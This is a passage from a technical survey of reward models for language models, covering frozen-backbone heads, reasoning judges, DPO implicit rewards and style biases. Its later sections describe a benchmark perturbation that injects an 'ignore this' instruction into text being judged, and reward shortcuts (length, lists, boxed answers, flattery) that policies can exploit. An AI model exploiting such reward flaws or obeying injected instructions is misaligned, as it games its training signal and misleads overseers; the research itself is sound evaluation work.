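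In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test of meaning. They took captions from the web and changed a detail, such as turning "a red fence" into "a blue fence". Without using human preference labels, they trained a linear head on a frozen image-and-text model, Qwen3-VL, to score the original caption above the altered one. In a pair like this, both captions have the same length and style, and only the picture shows which is right.

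With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, the head scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a benchmark of preference pairs about images. The head has only a few thousand weights, so the ability to compare a caption with a picture must have come from the backbone.

The training pairs still determined which differences the head rewarded. Li and colleagues split the altered captions by whether an older image model could detect the change, then trained a separate head on each half. The heads did about equally well on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting descriptions of things not in the picture. A backbone can represent many differences in meaning, and a benchmark score doesn't show which of them a reward model uses.

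### Layers and features

Reward heads normally read the last layer, but in frozen models another layer may work better. Li and colleagues found that the most useful layer was 4 layers below the top in the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 12 below in the two largest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reading a lower layer instead of the last added 5.8 points. In the image generator that Yang and colleagues used, accuracy rose from 58.7% at the first of 38 layers to 72.0% at the 25th, then declined. A plausible reason is that the final layers specialize in producing the output and keep less of the information needed for judging.

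In two fine-tuned reward models, by contrast, probes on the top layer did better than probes on any of three lower layers, according to *Probing Preference Representations* (2025). *reward-lens* (2026), which traces how a preference develops from layer to layer, reports a similar result for a Skywork reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B. The model's preference for the better response settled around layer 29 of 32, about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity.

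Fine-tuning may therefore move useful information towards the end of the network, where the head can use it. That would help explain why a head on the last layer of a frozen language model does comparatively poorly even with plenty of labels. The evidence is indirect, since the frozen models here process images and the fine-tuned ones process text. Measuring every layer of one text model before and after preference training would be a better test.

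The hidden states of a fine-tuned model can also distinguish several ways in which a response is bad, which a single score does not reveal. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 95,000 preference pairs, froze them, and then trained five linear probes on their hidden states, using scores from two other language models. The probes rated accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. When the researchers made a response worse in one of these respects, the matching probe's score fell the most.

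Researchers can break hidden states down further with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as an apology or a piece of code. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes SARM, a reward model with a pretrained sparse autoencoder built into it. In simplified form, its score is

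r(x, y) = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_M z_M,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and vᵢ is that feature's weight in the score. Nearly all the z values are zero for any one text, so a developer can trace a score back to a handful of features. Ordinary preference pairs are enough to train the model, and nobody has to label separate qualities such as accuracy or clarity.

SARM's autoencoder is pretrained, which fits the idea that preference training mostly attaches values to distinctions a language model already makes. But a feature can be easy to interpret and still have little to do with meaning, since one that responds to bullet points is as recognizable as one that responds to factual corrections. Whether a score rests on meaning therefore depends on which features are weighted most heavily.

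### Preferences learned in one language and used in another

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps most of its meaning. A reward model that learned to judge content from English responses should therefore still work on Turkish ones if its backbone can process Turkish, whereas a model that learned only which English words people like would be useless for them.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned multilingual backbones on human judgments in one language, then used the resulting reward models in another. They tested summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and chatbot conversations in three of these languages. They used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and, with summaries, also for reinforcement learning. In the most successful cases, people preferred the resulting responses to those of the supervised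 fine-tuned (SFT) model more than 70% of the time.

For summaries, reward models trained only on preferences in a different language from the target had an average win rate of 58.8% with best-of-N sampling, as judged by a large Google model. The average covers all 30 combinations of training and target language. This was slightly better than the 57.5% from translating the preference data into the target language and training a new reward model on it.

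Transfer didn't depend on the languages being related, either. In reinforcement learning for English summaries, the most helpful reward model from another language was the Vietnamese one. Wu and colleagues also couldn't predict the results from grammatical similarity or from how much text in each language the backbone was pretrained on. The Russian reward model transferred relatively poorly, and Russian was the only language in the study with a different alphabet, but one case is too few to say whether the script was the cause.

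Sometimes a reward model from another language worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for particular words, and that a policy can exploit these only if it writes in the same language. They tested this by predicting each reward model's scores from word counts. The counts accounted for 65% of the variation when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another, a very small difference in the expected direction.

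Those percentages don't show that the reward model itself only counts words. Wu and colleagues fitted a new set of word weights for each reward model and language, and words are correlated with content. A summary that covers the main events will tend to contain the words for them.

Length is a more serious alternative explanation, because a reward model that had only learned to prefer long responses would also work in Turkish. In the conversation experiments, some reward models predicted human choices less accurately than a simple rule based on length. The models agreed with that rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone. Transfer between languages therefore rules out an explanation based on particular words, but not one based on length or layout.

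Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested reward models on a multilingual version of RewardBench, a harder benchmark. Models trained on English preferences scored 3% to 4% higher on average than those trained on preferences in the language of the test. Length is less likely to explain this result, because in many RewardBench pairs one response is worse because of a specific error.

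Existing reward models still do worse outside English, especially in languages with little training data, according to *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025). Qwen3 4B, asked to judge responses without special training, scored 88.0 on RewardBench and averaged 84.5 on a version in 23 languages. Qwen3 8B scored 88.8 and 86.6. These small gaps suggest that most of the ability to judge carries over to other languages, though less of it does when the backbone knows the language poorly. Anugraha and colleagues found that English remained the best language for instructions and reasoning, even after they had trained judges on 72 languages.

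### Predicting the score before seeing a response

Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that average scores are predictable from the prompt, but Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that they partly are. Their test used 4,000 prompts, divided equally among coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from each of five policies and averaged the scores. A separate pretrained model turned each prompt into a vector v(x) of 1,024 numbers, and a linear model θ learned to predict the average:

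θ · v(x) ≈ average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses y.

They trained θ on half the prompts and tested it on the other half. The table gives R², the share of variation that the predictions accounted for, as a range over the five policies. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average for that category.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instructions | Chat |
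|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Prompts with similar vectors tend to have similar average scores, so the scores follow the content of the prompt to some extent. Some of this pattern comes from differences between broad categories. If a reward model scores most coding answers higher than most chat answers, recognizing the category is enough to predict some of the variation. The vectors usually predict scores less well within a category, and two of the three reward models were barely predictable for mathematics and instruction following.

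Average scores could also be predictable for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a constant that depends on the topic and doesn't affect which response wins. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions in a way that avoids this problem. They predicted each policy's average score on a prompt and sent the prompt to the policy with the highest prediction, with an adjustment for cost. Any constant for the prompt is the same for every policy, so it cancels out. This method beat always using the same policy, and with two of the three reward models it also beat choosing the best policy for each category. The prompt's vector therefore contained information about which policy would score higher, beyond the broad type of task.

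Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that the predictability may come from the pretrained backbone. They also offer a simpler explanation, that reward models may learn to give low scores to certain kinds of response, such as refusals, whatever the prompt. They call both explanations speculation, and their experiment can't test the backbone explanation because all three reward models had pretrained backbones.

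## Scoring with the language model's own probabilities and judgments

If a language model already represents most of what a score requires, it might be able to score responses without a reward head or fine-tuning. Developers can ask a chat model whether a response is good. The model also gives every possible response a probability, which might serve as a score. Researchers have tried both methods, with and without further training. Comparing the results with those of ordinary reward models helps show what fine-tuning contributes.

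### Asking for a verdict

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and gives its judgment in words. The simplest kind needs only a prompt. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, using RM-Bench, a benchmark that combines subtle errors with differences in style. Asking whether a response was good, and using the probability of "YES" as the score, picked the better response 64.6% of the time. Showing two responses and asking whether the second was better gave 61.4%. Asking for a whole number from 1 to 10 gave 44.2%, which is worse than guessing. Ties probably explain the low score, since a correct response and a slightly wrong one can easily both get an 8.

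The probability of "YES" is closer to a reward head than it looks. The output layer has one row of weights for each token, so

ln(P(YES) / P(NO)) = (w_YES − w_NO) · h,

where h is the hidden state just after the question. If P(YES) is 0.8 and P(NO) is 0.2, the result is ln 4, or about 1.39. This is a reward head whose weights come from the language model's earlier training instead of starting at random.

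### Reasoning before the verdict

A reward head has to compute its score in a single pass over the text. A model that generates text can first work out that a runny yolk takes about six minutes, then check both responses against that.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to do this. Following its prompt, the model first decides whether a question calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and grades both responses against them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 for choosing the other. They also applied the reinforcement learning stage to models that the AI company DeepSeek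 had already trained to reason.

| Model | How it judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Reward head | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Reward head | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen2.5 | Trained reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 | Trained reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
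| RM-R1 32B, from a DeepSeek reasoning model | Trained reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |

The reward heads led on RewardBench and the large reasoning judges led on RM-Bench, mostly because of mathematics and code. There the best judge reached 91.8% and 74.1%, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models. The 7-billion-parameter judge had no such advantage over a reward head of similar size. (RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday use.)

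These models differ in backbone and training data. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison by building several kinds of reward model from Gemma 2 27B, with data as similar as the formats allowed. Their generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles suited to the prompt, uses them to critique each response, and rates each response from 1 to 10. To make the ratings finer, they sampled 32 judgments and summed the scores. PPE, another benchmark, has one part based on human preferences and one with checkable answers.

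| Model built from Gemma 2 27B | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| One written judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32 judgments, summed | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Best 16 of 32 judgments, summed | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The averages hide large differences in both directions. The reward head was 11 points worse on RMB but 7 points better on questions with checkable answers. The strongest version of the generative model needed an ordinary reward model to select the 16 best judgments.

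The two studies seem to disagree about correctness, where written judgments did worse than a reward head in one and much better in the other. A plausible reason is that RM-R1 solves the problem first, while DeepSeek-GRM mainly criticizes the answers it receives. Long reasoning does not always help, though. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, known for its long chains of reasoning, as a judge on 300 RewardBench items, and it did worse than a smaller model they had trained to write critiques.

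The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that generative models generalize better than reward heads to unfamiliar kinds of data. *GRAM* (2025) provides some evidence that they can also do better with the same backbone. It compared three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using RewardBench. Its own model, which learned from unlabeled text as well as preferences, beat a plain reward head by 11.0 points and a plain generative model by 5.1, so the plain generative model beat the head by about 6 points.

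### Better reasons and lower costs

A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason, and rewarding only correct verdicts does not discourage this. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a training method in which another language model grades the judge's written reasons, and the reward is that grade multiplied by the reward for the verdict. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, this improved two Qwen3 judges by more than 7% over training on verdicts alone. When only the reasons were rewarded, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (2026) also trains judges on how they justify a verdict. According to *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), researchers had concentrated on making the reasoning longer, although the best way to reason depends on the task.

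Longer reasoning takes much more computation. A reward head processes the prompt and response once without generating text, whereas a judge that generates 500 tokens needs hundreds of further steps, each depending on the previous one. At that length, judging the 2 million responses in Ziegler and colleagues' early runs would mean generating a billion tokens, and voting over 32 judgments per response would raise this to 32 billion.

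Another disadvantage of judges that only compare pairs, like RM-R1, is that they can't score a single response. Choosing the best of 16 responses therefore takes 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 120 if the judge compares every pair.

Two methods try to limit computation by reserving long reasoning for hard cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a model that answers five times in parallel and reasons at length only if agreement among the answers falls below 0.8. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses one backbone for both quick scalar scoring and slow written reasoning. The backbone can switch between them and reuse the text it has already processed.

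On current evidence, large reasoning judges lead in mathematics and code, where solving the problem helps most with judging the answer. Reward heads remain strong on RewardBench and are the practical choice when a system needs millions of scores. The size of the judges' current lead is uncertain because many comparisons use older reward heads. *RightDiff* (November 2026) compares its generative model with scalar models that mostly date from 2024, and a reward head on a current backbone might do much better.

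### The reward implicit in a policy

A generative reward model must be prompted to judge a response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no such prompt because it computes the score from the probability the language model assigns to the response.

The score follows from the penalized objective of RLHF, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref. Define a new policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

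π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β · ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π is π*. So π* is the best policy for the reward r, and we can also recover r from π*, up to a constant for each prompt.

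Suppose the only possible answers to the egg question are A (six minutes) and B (twelve minutes), with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. The reference policy wrongly favors B, giving A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. With β = 1, Z is 0.2 · e² + 0.8 · e^0.5 ≈ 2.80, and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.528 and B 0.472. The implicit rewards are ln(0.528 / 0.2) ≈ 0.97 for A and ln(0.472 / 0.8) ≈ −0.53 for B. They differ by 1.5, as the original rewards do. The two answers are now almost equally likely, but training raised A's probability and lowered B's, and the implicit reward measures that change.

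DPO puts this log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward head's score. The constant β · ln Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training then produces one network that is both a policy and a reward model.

### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

An implicit reward and a reward head differ noticeably in how well they rank responses, even when they share the same backbone, data and loss. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained both on about 72,000 preference pairs and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly.

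| Backbone | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 84.4 |

The gap almost doubled from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, so a better backbone doesn't solve the problem. The one advantage of implicit rewards was in judging incomplete responses. Given only the first half of each response, the 32-billion-parameter version was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary reward head, because an implicit reward builds up token by token while the head learns to give a score only at the end.

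Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each kind of score spreads what it learns from one response to others. They calculated how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of some other response, with the backbone's hidden states held fixed. With a reward head, the change is proportional to

h(other) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

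Training raises a response's score if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's, regardless of wording. For an implicit reward, the change in score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Matching tokens contribute positively when their contexts have similar hidden states. Different tokens can contribute negatively, especially if either would have been likely in the other's place. Synonyms are likely in each other's place, so training can lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response.

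Suppose, for example, that each response is a single token, with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected. The loss depends on the two tokens' rows in the output layer, and training changes only those rows. The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same, so the implicit reward gives those two responses equal scores however long training lasts. A reward head, however, uses the same weights for every response, so it can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if their hidden states differ in the same way as those of "Yes" and "No".

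Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labeled as chosen, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the responses were reworded, the reward heads still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, because they had learned to prefer particular words and their preference reversed when the words changed.

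The result was less extreme with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat preferences or on mathematics, without freezing the backbone. They tested the chat models on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
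| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Reward heads did better than implicit rewards when the wording changed but the task stayed the same, though rewording still lowered their score in chat by almost 9 points. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, implicit rewards did better by 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

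They also tested another common explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit reward belongs to a model that also writes responses, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognizing one. They asked for a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward recognized 99.3% of the correct routes, slightly more than the reward head, although its model couldn't produce any. A high score requires only that a correct answer become more likely than it was before training, and an answer can become a thousand times as likely and still be very rare.

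Razin and colleagues trained generative models to answer "Yes" or "No", and these models behaved like reward heads, as the formula for P(YES) suggests. The behavior apparently depends on whether the score comes from a hidden state that summarizes the response or from the probabilities of the response's own words.

### A reward without preference training

Li and colleagues go further than DPO, arguing that ordinary next-token training already produces a general reward model without any preference data.

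Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behavior. Suppose the authors of the training text acted like experts, so that the chance of writing a response grew exponentially with its true reward. The reward that best explains their writing is then the one that makes the text most probable. Next-token training also looks for the model that makes the text most probable, so the solution is already in the language model's outputs. For a whole response, the reward works out as

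r(x, y) = α · ln π(y | x) + V(x),

where α is a constant and V(x) depends only on the prompt. For responses to the same prompt, the best one is therefore simply the most probable one.

The assumption about experts matters because text on the web includes jokes, errors and popular myths, and a myth can be more probable than its correction. In the egg example, the reference policy gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.8, so this rule would choose it. The formula also fails the invariance test because it scores each phrasing by its probability. If one phrasing of a correct answer is a hundred times as likely as another, their scores differ by ln 100 (about 4.6) when α = 1, although they mean the same thing.

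Li and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities from this reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. With α = 1 and 200 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01, and a real language model is unlikely to be that accurate in every context.

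Despite these objections, the method scored 70.2 on RM-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 64.6 for the best of the three prompts and 70.1 for the best of four trained reward models. It scored 84.7 on chat, well above all of the prompts and reward models, but only 56.7 on mathematics and 53.2 on code, which is not much better than guessing.

But the experiment is not a clean test of the theory, because Alibaba had already trained the Instruct model on preferences, which may account for part of the score. Li and colleagues also departed from their formula by giving later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, each token counted 7% less than the one before, until the weight reached a floor of 3% after about 50 tokens, so a response's score depended mostly on how it began. They used different settings for another benchmark.

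They also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised its average on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. The theory predicts a gain because, after reinforcement learning, errors should grow in proportion to the response's length instead of its square. It also predicts that repeating the process would add nothing. But Li and colleagues don't report a training run with random rewards, which had also helped a smaller Qwen model on one of Jiang and colleagues' mathematics tests. Li and colleagues warn that a model rewarded by its own probabilities could reinforce its biases and factual errors.

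### Pretraining on comparisons

Next-token prediction never requires a model to compare two answers to the same question. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, added a training stage that does. Their method, POLAR, begins with a pretrained language model and a large collection of responses from many other models. For each prompt, it takes two responses from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another, B. The loss is

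−ln σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B)),

so the reward model learns to give two responses a higher score when the same model wrote both. Nobody has to say which response is better. The idea comes from the log-ratio formula, in which a reward measures how a target policy differs from the starting one.

People supply the standard in a short second stage. They rank three responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to compare the other two with the best and score the second-best above the worst. POLAR needs a reference response whenever it scores a response, so it suits training on a fixed set of prompts.

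On RMB's science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human preferences 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best of five existing reward models. Dou and colleagues tested each of those five models with and without the reference and reported the better result.

The reinforcement learning results show which part of the method helps. The table gives an 8-billion-parameter policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after training with different reward models. The policy averaged 56.5 before this training.

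| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Fine-tuning with a reference response | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference response and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The extra pretraining added about 3 points with the small reward model and 2 with the larger one, more than the reference response added. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references left the policy at 56.4, so copying good answers doesn't explain the gain. A preference benchmark would not have revealed the full gain, because reward models without the extra stage predicted human choices reasonably well.

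These gains suggest that ordinary pretraining gives a model too little practice at distinguishing between answers to the same question. Askell and colleagues' earlier stage of training on public votes, which helped most when labels were scarce, also supports this. But POLAR's extra stage also exposes the reward model to many chatbot responses, which could explain the gains by itself. Dou and colleagues' comparisons don't rule this out because they don't include a model trained only to predict the same text. Two chatbots can also differ in habits unrelated to quality, such as how often they use headings, and the reward model learns which differences matter only from the human rankings.

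### What fine-tuning selects

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why a choice like this is necessary. They used preference data from *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, in which people in different fields favor different answers to the same question. They scored each response by the probability the model assigned to it, and changed only the instructions at the start of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the model agreed with each field's preference.

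| Instructions | Academic | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

With academic instructions, the model chose the academic answer in 77% of pairs, but with instructions for literature and art, it chose the other answer in 68% of them. It could apply at least four standards, and the backbone alone doesn't determine which one a reward model should use.

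An instruction can set a standard that someone can describe. Preference pairs can also teach a model a standard that nobody has written down, such as how much extra detail justifies a longer answer. A chat-trained model has usually learned part of that standard already. On RewardBench, Anugraha and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B as a judge without further training, and it almost matched the best of Ahrabian and colleagues' fine-tuned reward models. It had the advantage of processing both responses at once, and its developer had already trained it to recognize what a good answer usually looks like.

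Fine-tuning a reward head also puts these judgments on a common scale. Ratings from 1 to 10 often tie, and a response's log-probability falls with every added token, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a given score difference means the same probability of being preferred, whether the higher-scoring response is more accurate, more complete or better in tone. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward heads also produced larger gaps between responses than implicit rewards did, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Larger gaps give reinforcement learning a clearer signal about which responses to make more likely.

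## Where scores follow surface features instead of meaning

A language model's hidden states can represent what a response means without the reward score depending on that meaning. Fine-tuning determines which features in those states affect the score. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as chosen responses score higher relative to rejected ones, whether the difference comes from a corrected fact or an extra paragraph.

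### Why training finds shortcuts

Suppose labelers chose the longer response in 80% of the pairs. A reward model could ignore what the responses mean and score the longer one higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The formula would then correctly predict that labelers prefer the longer response 80% of the time, and the average loss would be 0.50 instead of the 0.69 it would be if both responses got equal scores.

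This shortcut also weakens the signal for learning anything better. Each pair's correction is proportional to the probability the model gives to the response the labeler rejected, which starts at 0.5. Once the model has learned the length rule, that probability is 0.2 for pairs that fit the rule and 0.8 for the rest, or 0.32 on average. A feature that always identified the better response would then get about a third less training signal. If every pair fit the rule, the score gap between the two responses could keep growing, and the signal would shrink to almost nothing. Networks tend to learn simple features first, so length can use up much of the signal before the model has learned to check facts.

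Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found signs of this in Anthropic's public preference dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and measured the strength of each preference by the average gap between the chosen and rejected scores. In one pair with a strong preference, the user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one complies. They then split the pairs into ten groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each group.

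The model trained on the group with the strongest preferences was not the most accurate, even though that group's labels are nearly always right. (GPT-4 agreed with the labels on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs in a held-out set.) The model's training loss quickly fell to zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned surface patterns. For pairs like the one about the singer, it might be able to pick the preferred response just by favoring responses that begin with "No".

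Softer labels helped. They treat each label as probably right instead of certainly right:

loss = −(1 − α) · ln σ(d) − α · ln(1 − σ(d)),

where d is the chosen response's lead. With α = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a lead of about 2.2, and a wider lead raises it again. An easy feature can no longer drive the loss to zero by widening the gap, and the reward model became considerably more accurate on held-out pairs. The loss curves don't reveal which patterns the first model had learned, though, and plain overconfidence could produce similar ones.

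For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on those labels. Reward models trained only on the two groups with the weakest preferences did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and reversing the labels improved them.

Such labels are common because people disagree. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labeled its data, compared with 73% among InstructGPT's labelers. At 73%, even a scorer that always picked the more popular response would match an individual labeler at most about 84% of the time. A reward model can fit the remaining labels only by memorizing them or by using features that happen to match them.

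### Style against correctness

One 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which made the sentence wrong. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

The example comes from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to test for such errors systematically. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect responses, so the two usually have the same author. Each response has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The benchmark compares every correct version with every incorrect one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. In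 "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones the styles match, and in "hard" ones the incorrect response is more elaborate.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-Reward 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct (implicit reward) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

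If style had no effect, the first three columns would be equal. The Skywork model picked the correct response about three-quarters of the time when the styles matched, but less than half the time when the wrong response was more elaborate. It could often detect the errors, but style outweighed them. The Nemotron model, with over 40 times as many parameters, was less sensitive to style but no better on average. SOLAR, a chat model, had the opposite bias and did best when the correct response was plainer.

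These scores date from 2024. Chen and colleagues' best reasoning judge reached an average of 83.9 the following year.

Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models with the policies trained on the same data. Higher hard scores in chat for the reward models correlated with smaller drops in the policies' ratings when the evaluation controlled for style. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a policy can inherit its reward model's bias toward certain formatting.

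### Rewriting without changing the meaning

RM-Bench tests both sensitivity and invariance, while *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) focuses on invariance. It alters RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes paraphrase the text, add typos or put spaces around punctuation. Others are meant to mislead, such as pasting the chosen response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.

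All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the text was changed, and some fell below chance on some of the 28 changes. Larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, and generative models lost about as much as those with reward heads. Among the models with reward heads, the one that was most accurate on the original text no longer ranked first after 18 of the changes.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". This flaw lets a reward model pick the correct solution from its format alone. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the apparent skill at mathematics was a preference for the boxed format.

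Some of these failures are more serious than others. On a standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing lowered the score by 5 to 12 points, depending on the section of RewardBench. The other changes lowered it by an average of 9 points on Safety and 16 to 22 on the other sections. Many of these other changes produce text that is rare in reward model training data, so a model may misjudge a response full of typos simply because it has trouble processing the text. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and it may also have changed the meaning in places.

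### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style influences reward models more than it influences people. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result without that feature, so that both versions had gone through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork data.

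Reward models preferred a version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and a longer version in 60.1%. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was over 50% for unnecessary jargon and also for vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For flattery, the reward models' preferences were close to people's, but chat models acting as judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

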